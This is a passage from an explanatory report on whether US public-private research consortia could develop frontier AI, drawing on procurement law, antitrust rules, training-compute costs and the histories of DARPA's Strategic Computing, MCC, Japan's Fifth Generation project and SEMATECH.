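# Public-private research consortia as a route to frontier AI development in the United States

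## What a research consortium is and what frontier AI costs

A public-private research consortium is a formal group of companies, often joined by universities and government laboratories, that shares the cost and results of agreed research, partly with public money. In the United States, such groups and looser programmes that resemble them have worked on computer chips, supercomputers and vaccines. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has so far come almost entirely from private companies, which raise the money from investors and customers. The government could try to develop it jointly with those companies, through the agencies that already fund research. The record of earlier programmes can partly show whether that would go well, but any such effort would also be limited by what the law lets an agency and a company agree to and by how much frontier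 AI costs.

### Agencies, laboratories and buyers

A research agency funds and directs research that others mostly carry out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pursues breakthrough technology for the Pentagon, runs no laboratories. Its programme managers choose a problem, pick teams from companies and universities, and drop teams that fall behind. The National Science Foundation mainly funds university science, and the Energy Department's Office of Science funds physics, computing and related fields.

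A government laboratory does the research itself, with its own staff and machines. In practice the distinction is less clear, because the government owns most of the Energy Department's laboratories but hires a university or company to run them. Similarly, NASA sets the broad goals for its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech manages it. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a privately run centre of this type for the Commerce Department, largely because of pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most federal workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. FAS has a reason to stress this gap because it wants its laboratory, but the gap also counts in favour of the agency route, because an agency that pays a company to do the work does not have to hire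 the company's researchers.

An ordinary government buyer wants something it can use and can usually describe in advance, but a research agency often wants a capability to exist regardless of who uses it, and may not be able to describe it beforehand.

### The instruments

The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when it mainly wants goods or services for the government's own use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying, supplies most of the contract's terms. When the agency mainly wants to support someone else's work for a public purpose, such as research at a university or company, it uses a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved and a grant if it does not.

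Who owns the results is a separate question. For inventions, the main rule is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which usually lets universities and small firms keep title to what they invent with federal money, while the government keeps a licence to use it. Later presidential orders gave large firms similar terms at many agencies. These rules cover patents, but a trained AI model is a very large file of numbers (its "weights"), which looks more like software or data than an invention. The data clause of the agreement is therefore probably a better guide than the patent clause to who would control a publicly funded model.

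Under several of these instruments, an agency can require cost-sharing, which means the company must pay a stated part of the bill. This gives the company a reason to turn down projects it does not believe in, because its own money is at stake. But the projects it believes in most are the ones it might have paid for anyway.

A national laboratory can also work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is different from a cooperative agreement. Both sides do the work. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property but may not give the company funds, while the company may contribute all of these and funds. Each side can keep its own employees' inventions. The company also gets the option of an exclusive licence to inventions the laboratory's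 employees make under the agreement, within a field agreed beforehand. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes and, in exceptional circumstances such as an unmet health or safety need, can make an exclusive licensee share the invention.

According to *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016), most of the Energy Department's laboratories have to recover their full costs, so the company often pays for the laboratory's share of a CRADA too. The guide also notes that the laboratory can keep data from the joint work confidential for up to five years, and that a company that only wants time on a laboratory's specialised facilities can sign a user agreement. Under these agreements, researchers who intend to publish typically pay nothing, while those who want to keep their results secret pay the full cost. The Defense Acquisition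 University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, warns in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* against using a CRADA simply to acquire products or services. A CRADA can therefore give an AI company expertise, scientific data or machine time, as in the Energy Department's current Genesis Mission, but it cannot pay for the company's own training of a model.

The other transaction agreement is much looser. Congress first let DARPA use it for research in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2022) that the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply, so the parties negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the intellectual property. The company does the work. For research, the government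 should pay no more than the other parties combined, where the department finds that practicable. A prototype agreement needs no cost-sharing if, for instance, at least one "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. This is roughly a firm that has not worked under the full federal cost accounting standards for a year. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the department can move to production with the same company without a new competition.

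That category includes Microsoft, which GAO classed as nontraditional in a second report with the same main title, *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The leading AI developers could presumably qualify too. The department's commitments for prototypes and production under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. It is hard to judge how well the agreements work, because the department could not tell GAO how many prototypes had led to production. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, and officials said one reason was that they could then see the contractor's costs. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then cut the programme back after technical problems and delays. An AI company that would refuse an ordinary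 contract might well sign one of these agreements, but that is little evidence that the government would get a good model at a fair price.

### Two meanings of "consortium"

In current defence practice, a consortium is usually a pool of potential suppliers with an outside manager, typically a nonprofit. Members pay dues and can bid for work that outsiders cannot. The government pays the manager to recruit members, send out requests for proposals and handle the paperwork. The government chooses the winner of each project, and its money usually passes through the manager to the member that does the work. Ownership depends on the terms the parties negotiate, and the membership agreement can set principles for how members handle each other's secrets and intellectual property.

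These arrangements are common. Researchers at George Mason University counted 42 such consortia as of May 2022, 38 of them with the Defense Department. GAO found that the department had committed $24.3 billion through consortia in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, almost all of it for prototypes. Research accounted for $34.6 million, about 0.14 per cent, all under a single Navy agreement. Under that agreement, 11 major shipyards work on cutting the cost of building and repairing ships and share what they learn across the industry.

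The shipyards are much closer than the supplier pools to what people mean when they propose an AI consortium. Research consortia have a legal basis and some precedent. Officials at DARPA, the agency best known for ambitious computing research, told GAO that it made agreements in the 1990s with groups of companies that had formed by themselves, but that it has not done so since. DARPA also rarely uses managed consortia. Its officials said that good teams already come to them, that researchers find partners without help, and that they would rather spend a manager's fee on research.

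### Why rivals would research together

Competing companies often face the same problem and would each have to pay to solve it alone. Sometimes the solution would leak to the others anyway, or is useful only if they all adopt it. GAO describes an Army project for low-light cameras in which the companies had to use common interfaces, and a consortium made it easier for them to share the information they needed. In AI, methods for testing a model's safety or protecting its weights from theft look like reasonable candidates for shared work. Leading firms would be harder to persuade to build a frontier model together, because they compete on their models.

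Competitors that plan research together also risk an antitrust lawsuit. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm, and a successful private plaintiff can normally collect three times its loss. Congress reduced both risks in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the act, courts must judge a joint research venture by whether it is reasonable, considering its effects on competition. If the venture notifies the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its members and purpose within 90 days of the written agreement, a plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct covered by the notice recovers only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

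This falls well short of immunity. The government publishes the notice but does not approve the venture, and members can still lose in court. The protection does not cover dividing a market between competitors, or exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. In 1984 it also excluded joint commercial production, but the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* extended it to the joint production of a "product, process, or service", which seems broad enough to include companies that train and run a model together. The limit on damages applies to production only if the main facilities are in the United States and the companies' controlling owners meet a nationality test.

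So does an agreement to restrict the members' other research, unless they reasonably need it to stop someone misusing the venture's secrets. On the statute's plain wording, Congress has made it safer for AI companies to do research together than to agree to slow down or not run certain experiments. Such an agreement might still survive under ordinary antitrust law, but the companies would have to defend it without the help that Congress gave to joint research.

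### What the frontier costs

A training run is the single long computation that produces a model from data. Compute is the amount of computation that training or running a model takes, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. For language models there is a handy approximation,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of adjustable numbers in the model (its parameters) and D the number of word fragments in the training data. If a developer doubles both the model and the data, the compute quadruples.

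As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The standard AI chips of 2023 and 2024 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve roughly 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would need nearly five months to do that much computation. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for the closed models of 2026, so the Grok 4 figure is probably a lower bound for today's frontier models.

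Private money has followed on a matching scale. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. In the report's chapter *Economy* (2026), Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison probably understates Chinese investment, because state-guided funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The largest American technology companies plan even greater capital spending. Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", reported a Financial Times count, made after first-quarter results, that put the four companies' plans at $725 billion, up 77% on 2025. The US private investment and capital spending totals measure different things and partly overlap, so adding them would be wrong.

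Federal budgets for AI research are tiny beside either total. Civilian agencies have been spending on the order of a few billion dollars a year, spread over many subjects. A firmer figure is the roughly $18 billion that the Pentagon committed through other transaction agreements in 2024, which covered purchases such as missiles and headsets. Even if all of it had gone to AI, it would have equalled only about 2.5% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. As an example of what a research centre costs, FAS cites the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million.

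Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left an Energy Department computing centre and later joined Microsoft, thinks the contest between government and industry is already over. In informal notes, he writes that a 50-megawatt site sounds big to the government but not to industry, and he sees the remaining public role as mainly in safety, security and AI for science. This is an opinion from industry's side, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, equal to nearly 600 sites of 50 megawatts.

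I would not conclude from this that the government is priced out.

Most of that capital spending buys data centres that serve customers, and a single training run costs far less. FAS puts the cost of building an industry-scale model from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate may be low for the newest models, but a large agency could still afford it. Proposals for a national project rely on estimates that a determined government could pay for a larger run than any company has yet attempted. It is harder to fund the data centre, the staff, the failed experiments that come before the run, and the repetition of the whole process when a competitor releases something better a few months later.

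### Five questions for every programme

Earlier programmes had very different goals, and the answer to whether they worked tends to depend on who is asking. Five narrower questions make the programmes easier to compare.

1. Was the target known in advance? An agency that can describe what it wants can set milestones and pay on delivery. If it cannot, it is paying for a search, and has to decide along the way which failures are informative and which are just failures.
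2. Who paid, and who did the work? The headline budget often hides this, since a company's share may consist of staff time or equipment rather than cash.
3. What did the programme deliver, compared with what its sponsors promised at the start? Sponsors have a habit of finding new aims once the old ones look out of reach.
4. How much of the result was additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the public money? Nobody can observe the world in which the government stayed out, so the answer is always an estimate. It matters a great deal in AI, where companies are already spending so much.
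5. Who controlled the result? With a chip or a vaccine this is mostly a matter of patents, supply and price. With a frontier model it also means who holds the weights, and who can decide that nobody should run them.

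## Strategic Computing: DARPA's attempt at machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983 DARPA proposed to build machines that could see, understand speech and help plan a battle. Over the next ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research for this purpose, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Of the older American programmes, this one came closest to a public attempt at frontier AI, because machine intelligence was itself the goal.

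DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history and later withdrew its support. The two historians never saw all the records they asked for, although they found little sign that anyone was hiding anything. They interviewed many of the people involved and found that the programme's veterans disagreed about what its goals had been.

In 1983, chips were improving quickly, and computer designers had workable ideas for parallel machines, in which many processors work on one problem at once. According to War on the Rocks, computing power looked like the main limit on AI. Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent computers, which worried Congress. The Reagan administration was also expanding the defence budget, and that year it announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles.

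### The pyramid

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared tools such as networks, research computers and a service that made experimental chips for researchers. The next layer was microelectronics, followed by parallel computers and then the abilities that would run on those computers: vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems. An expert system is a program that applies a large set of if-then rules, usually drawn from interviews with specialists. The top layer was three military applications, which were a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

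Kahn expected progress to come from the base upwards, while Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted demanding applications at the top to drive the research. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it was something of a fool's errand to name applications for such uncertain technology, but Cooper understood that DARPA needed them to win a larger budget. *Computer technology*, a historical review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the applications as intended to appeal to the armed services. The Army got the vehicle, the Air Force the pilot's assistant and the Navy the battle manager. Cooper was probably right about the budget, but naming applications meant publicly promising things that nobody yet knew how to do.

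DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), assigned development of the applications to industry and of most of the new computers to joint teams from universities and companies. Universities would be heavily involved in the most advanced AI research. DARPA did not want to draw computer scientists away from them, and it hoped that companies would use the results in their own products. It planned to share the cost of the applications with the armed services. Most of the work would be unclassified, and DARPA promised to make full use of the procurement rules that protected companies' trade secrets and patents. It also thought relying on American industry would help keep the results from leaking abroad.

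DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. A little over half of that $295 million was for the technology in the middle of the pyramid, and about a sixth was for the applications, which would receive more later. The plan gives the cost of the first five years as about $600 million in its summary and about $500 million in its management chapter. DARPA based the annual figure on a rough estimate that it needed about ten new research communities and another five to ten for applications, each with at least 100 professionals, at a cost of nearly $150 million a year at the peak.

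DARPA had spent over $100 million on Strategic Computing by the end of 1985, on 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry. Congress then cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget, and a deficit-reduction law of December 1985 forced further cuts across the government. Reagan exempted the missile shield, so the rest of the defence budget had to absorb its share of the cuts. Roland and Shiman's total of $1 billion averages $100 million a year, well below the planned peak.

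### What DARPA promised

The plan called for a land vehicle that would eventually cross up to 50 kilometres of open country on its own, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and report what it saw. DARPA estimated that its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, when existing expert systems had about 2,000 and applied 50 to 100 a second. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day could manage 30 to 40 million. The computing hardware had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

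The Pilot's Associate would monitor the aircraft's systems, warn of faults and threats, and communicate with the pilot by speech in a noisy cockpit. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could require several thousand rules, which would have to run perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. DARPA proposed to evaluate the Pilot's Associate by comparing pilots' combat performance with and without it on instrumented ranges. The naval system would estimate an enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and draft the orders for the one the commander chose. DARPA estimated that this system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

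DARPA had estimated how much computing power the vehicle would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments. This was a reasonable way to size a computer, but it assumed that the laboratory methods would work outdoors if they ran faster, which nobody had shown for vision in particular.

The dates were also ambitious. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was realistic. He found their answers too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected and the two sides compromised, though Kelly still thought the schedule too easy and the researchers thought it too hard.

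### The driverless vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for another $6 million of work. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, and other companies worked on route planning. DARPA soon added a demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings, so Martin Marietta had to build the vehicle mostly from off-the-shelf parts. It was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box ten feet high, with a video camera on top.

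An image processor sharpened the pictures from the vehicle's camera, and the software looked for the edges of the road. It used these to calculate a line of points along the centre of the road and plotted them on a three-dimensional grid. A second program checked these points against earlier ones and worked out a path. A third compared the path with the vehicle's position, which it got from a gyroscopic compass and wheel rotation, and corrected the steering. When the vision software failed, the vehicle could carry on for a short distance using stored data.

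In the first demonstration, near Denver, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour. It relied on its vision for 870 metres, or 86% of the distance, compared with the required 75%. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Six months later the vehicle had to reach 10 kilometres an hour on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 kilometres an hour, and turn around at a junction, this time without using stored data. Martin had added a laser scanner to measure distances. The vehicle passed, though it often behaved erratically.

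By the summer of 1987, software from Hughes, another contractor, could steer the vehicle across open country around gullies, bushes and rocks, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before. In November the vehicle reached the required 20 kilometres an hour on the road and averaged 14, above the required average of 10. It also steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

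The vehicle met the milestones of its formal demonstrations, although its top speed was a third of that promised in the 1983 plan. But the milestones were a poor guide to how well its vision software worked. The software made errors when low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles also caused errors. Maryland's first road-following method had worked in the laboratory, but on the test track it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat and failed on hills. The third could handle hills but not bends, and the fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

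The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that Martin spent much of its time looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and told Martin to keep the vehicle running as a test bed for other researchers, but few of them used it.

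The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus about $2 million for related research. The Army, which DARPA had expected to use the technology, had no plans for robotic combat vehicles. One officer, overlooking that the vehicle was experimental, complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

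Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile been working on its own van, Navlab, partly because its researchers could not get enough time on Martin's vehicle. DARPA funded Navlab but set no public deadlines, and in early tests the van drove at 10 centimetres a second. In the early 1990s the university built a successor, again with Defense Department money, that drove at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour on the highway. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. These networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and they are the basis of today's frontier models. Highway driving is much easier than crossing open country, so Navlab did not fulfil the 1983 promise either, but its results suggest that DARPA had written its milestones around the wrong methods.

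### Why the parts did not add up

Several of the causes were administrative. The vehicle needed vision software and fast parallel computers from other parts of the program, but DARPA signed Martin's contract before it signed contracts with the vision researchers. Two of them, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received their contracts in August 1985, after the first demonstration, and three others received theirs in 1986. Because the technology it needed did not exist yet, Martin bought what was on the market.

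It had little reason to change later. Martin's engineers could not risk a public failure, and an experimental program from a university was more likely to fail than one they had tuned to their own test track. Researchers who wanted to test their software had to travel to Denver, where Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used. The company was not connected to the ARPANET, the research network DARPA had created, until at least late 1987.

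The software would have been hard to combine anyway, because about a dozen vision contractors were working on separate pieces of the problem with different computers, programming languages and conventions. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, proposed that one contractor in each field combine everyone's work into a single system, set common standards, and pass an improved version to the application about every two years. He chose Carnegie Mellon for vision, but he left in 1985 and DARPA never formally adopted his plan. Carnegie Mellon did send software and advice to Martin, which helped the vehicle in its last year. But it concluded that components from other laboratories were hard to fit into its own system and rarely worked outdoors, and that it was better off writing them itself.

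Roland and Shiman describe this as a failure of "connection" between researchers, components and users. That is fair, but I doubt that better management would have saved the vehicle. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals may have been premature, and the record in computer vision supports that. Vision benefited less from faster computers than the other branches of AI did, because researchers had no general method for interpreting camera images. As late as 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers held that no single system could cope with every kind of road.

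The same gap made milestones awkward here. When engineers broadly know how to build something, such as a faster processor, the agency can use a milestone to check whether they are on schedule, and a processor that passes is usually useful for other work. Nobody knew how to make a computer understand a scene, so DARPA could only set a substitute goal, such as a speed on a particular stretch of road, and a sensible contractor would look for the easiest way to reach it. DARPA therefore learned little from each success about whether the underlying problem was closer to a solution.

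DARPA tried another approach in its vision research. It gave contractors two years, required working software at the end, and kept the right not to renew. This let the agency judge what a team had learned without having to predict in 1983 what would be possible in 1990. But it would have given Congress little to see. Kelly invited the press to watch the vehicle because visible progress protected the whole programme, which needed that protection when money was tight after 1985.

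### How the rest of the programme fared

Roland and Shiman judge the naval work the most successful of the three original applications. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the operations centre of the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, but kept it isolated from real operations. Navy officers used early versions and told the developers what to change. The plan was for five expert systems, the first of which would track the readiness of the fleet's ships and help allocate them. The work fell well short of the machine in the 1983 plan, but the Navy had set the requirements itself and wanted the result.

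The Air Force was also closely involved in the Pilot's Associate. It kept the description of the work loose so that the contractors could revise their objectives as they learned. The project produced demonstrations in flight simulators but did not put the promised kind of assistant into combat aircraft.

Speech recognition met its numerical targets, partly because faster computers helped, and language understanding found practical uses. Expert systems were more disappointing. DARPA had paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a general tool that could be adapted to almost any subject, and neither succeeded. Custom-built systems did improve, and by 1994 the Commerce Department put the world market for AI at about $900 million. But Edward Feigenbaum, who had pioneered expert systems, conceded that the first generation had proved narrow and brittle.

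DARPA scaled back its goals during the programme. By 1987 it had dropped the goal of having a vision system by 1993 that could carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings. Towards the end of the programme, it kept the parts that were working, mainly the parallel computers, and continued them under the name high-performance computing.

### The rivals in Austin and Tokyo

Several other large computing programmes, including Britain's Alvey Programme and the European Community's ESPRIT, began in the early 1980s, partly in response to Japan's. A private American consortium and the Japanese project are the most useful to compare with DARPA's programme because they had quite different backers.

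American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium, in 1982, largely out of fear of Japanese competition. Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former director of the National Security Agency, ran it from Austin, Texas. Its members, including Control Data, Honeywell and Motorola, lent it some of their researchers and gave it roughly $50 million to $75 million a year in the 1980s. Concern about MCC's antitrust position helped produce the 1984 act that reduced the legal risk of joint research.

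MCC worked on chip packaging, design software, databases and AI. Its best-known project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, so his team set out to write it down by hand, entering facts and rules such as that people who die stay dead, or that a glass of water should be carried upright. He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. His team eventually entered millions of such statements, and the project left MCC in the mid-1990s to become a separate company, but Cyc never taught itself on anything like the scale he had hoped. MCC produced some useful technology and patents, but its members often found the results hard to turn into products, and they lost interest as the fear of Japan faded. The board voted to close MCC in 2000.

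Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, with a short extension. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for a central institute in Tokyo, and companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent it researchers and built its machines. The project cost somewhat over 50 billion yen, or roughly $300 million to $400 million at the exchange rates of the time. It was based on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for conclusions that follow from them. The institute built parallel machines with hundreds of processors that did this quickly, and the software to run them. But few customers wanted specialised logic computers when ordinary workstations were getting faster and cheaper every year, and the machines did not converse or reason as the early publicity had suggested. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

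DARPA, a consortium of private companies and Japan's industry ministry all missed the same goal in the same decade. Most of their AI work assumed that intelligence would come from rules and facts that people wrote down. The privately funded consortium did no better than the two government programmes, so the results are poor evidence for or against public funding. They suggest that a sponsor who organises a whole programme around one theory of intelligence risks losing most of the investment if the theory is wrong. DARPA was somewhat less exposed to this risk than the Japanese ministry because it had also paid for parallel computers that were useful for other things.

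### Whether it was worth the money

The programme failed to produce the machine intelligence it had promised. Roland and Shiman say so plainly, and I see no good argument against their verdict.

Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, also wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead of AI. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. The criticism is a bit unfair, because the web runs on the internet, which grew out of earlier DARPA research, and Kahn had helped to design the internet's basic protocols. The 1983 plan also called wider network connections the most important part of the infrastructure. Bowen's example better shows that even a well-informed agency can miss the most important development in its own field.

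The first argument for the programme is its support for parallel computing. DARPA funded several new designs, including Carnegie Mellon's Warp and the Connection Machine, which used thousands of simple processors. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt in 1994, but parallel processing became standard in supercomputers and later in the training of AI models. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without DARPA. Other agencies and companies were also working on parallel machines, so it is safer to credit DARPA with speeding up the change than with causing it.

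American military planners used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the transport of troops and equipment during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. DARPA later made the bold claim that this one tool had more than repaid everything the agency had invested in AI over thirty years, and AI textbooks have repeated the claim.

A saving of that size is possible. The Defense Department put the cost of the war at about $61 billion, so a saving of $1 billion, as much as the whole of Strategic Computing cost, would have been less than 2% of that. But the claim comes from DARPA, which had spent the money and does not seem to have published a calculation that outsiders could check. Such a calculation would have to estimate how the planners would have managed without DART. They would have used their older, slower software, or perhaps a conventional program on a modern workstation, which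 might have delivered much of the gain without AI.

Any test of whether DART paid for DARPA's AI research would also have to settle how much of DART was AI, and experts did not agree on where to draw that line. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, once worked on a system to help run an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked how much AI it contained, he said "none". Roland and Shiman explain that, in his view, anything that had found an application was no longer AI. By that standard, DARPA's AI research could never have repaid its cost. A broad enough definition, however, would credit the research with almost any useful military software. DART was probably a success for the planners who used it, but the claim that it paid for thirty years of research remains unproven.

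## SEMATECH: a chip consortium half paid for by the government

In August 1987, 14 American chip and computer companies formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a research consortium to win back the lead in chip-making from Japan. The government matched their contributions, up to $100 million a year. The goal was much clearer than in Strategic Computing, because the members already made chips and wanted to make them with finer circuits and fewer faults. What the public money achieved is less clear. Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without the consortium.

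### Why competitors joined

Japan replaced the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985. The Pentagon did not want its weapons to depend on foreign chips, and in December 1987 Congress authorised it to help pay for SEMATECH. DARPA took over supervision in April 1988. The founders included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and AT&T, and the members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). The 1984 act on joint research had already reduced the members' antitrust risk. Only American-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's US subsidiary in 1988.

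Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. These limits favored large companies. A company with $5 billion in chip sales would have paid 0.3%, while one with $50 million would have paid 2%. GAO reported in 1989 that members had to cover at least half of an annual budget of about $200 million, and Congress appropriated $100 million for each of the first two fiscal years.

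Member companies also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months before returning to their companies. Member executives told GAO in 1991 that this was an effective way to transfer what the consortium had learned. GAO later interviewed 19 people who had returned, and 14 rated the experience valuable or very valuable.

The members decided what to research. DARPA attended board meetings and pressed for better planning, but Congress had deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the programme. SEMATECH could not sell chips under its by-laws. It placed no limits on members' own research, so a company could join without giving up any of its own projects.

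### From making chips to improving tools

SEMATECH first planned to run its own production line. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described three phases. In the first, the consortium would show that it could make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale with features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). In the second, it would shrink the features to 0.5 microns, and in the third it would aim for world leadership. More than 80% of the budget would go on work inside the consortium. DARPA doubted that the plan was good enough, and released money in May 1988 only after SEMATECH promised to produce a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

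In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Orders that low threatened the suppliers' survival, and if the suppliers failed, members would have had to rely on Japan for the machines as well. SEMATECH therefore moved money from manufacturing methods to contracts with equipment companies and dropped its work on testing and packaging finished chips. Projects with equipment makers took about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, up from under $30 million in 1989. GAO, which counted somewhat differently, put outside research at about 48% of the 1991 budget. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of the capacity of the production line it had built.

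GAO criticised SEMATECH for not studying the suppliers at the start. With better planning, the consortium might have built a cheaper facility for testing individual machines instead of a complete production line. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium needs to be able to change its plans, and the 1989 decision supports them. An agency with fixed milestones for the line might have kept paying for it while the companies that supplied its machines failed.

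The new policy made it harder to reserve the benefits for members. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers objected because they needed customers worldwide, and Japan alone bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH ended the exclusive period and kept only its members' right to order and receive new machines first. American taxpayers were now helping to pay for tools that Japanese chipmakers could also buy.

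LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later, which left 11 members. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. AT&T also reserved its right to leave. Most of the smaller chipmakers had never joined. Executives at ten non-member companies spoke to GAO, and most said they could not afford the minimum dues. Their companies had benefited only slightly, if at all, although five of the ten thought SEMATECH was making a moderate or greater difference to the industry's competitiveness.

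Nobody had set criteria for ending the federal contribution. In 1992 DARPA proposed replacing the earmarked grant with money for individual microelectronics projects, but Congress renewed the funding in 1993. In mid-1994 SEMATECH itself announced that it would stop taking the grant. GAO's *Financial Management* (1995) gives 31 December 1996 as the date after which SEMATECH would no longer seek federal money. Nine fiscal years of grants at just under $100 million each add up to somewhat less than $900 million. The consortium continued on its members' money, and the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) describes how it became International SEMATECH, a private collaboration with foreign members.

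### Did the subsidy add research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of what a consortium like this does.

The "commitment" hypothesis holds that companies do too little research that also helps their competitors, because each would rather wait for another to do it. A consortium commits its members to paying for this research, so their total research spending should rise. But membership is voluntary, and a SEMATECH member could leave on two years' notice, so companies need a reason to join and stay. Under this hypothesis, the federal match and early access to equipment were essential, and the subsidy was justified because the research benefited companies that had not paid for it.

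Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the companies would have done the research anyway, but separately. All 14 might have tested the same new machine. A consortium can test it once and share the results, so the members can spend less and know just as much. It has to require a minimum contribution, since otherwise each member would pay nothing and use the others' results. The savings are reason enough to join, so the members don't need a subsidy.

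The economists expressed the second idea in a short formula:

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

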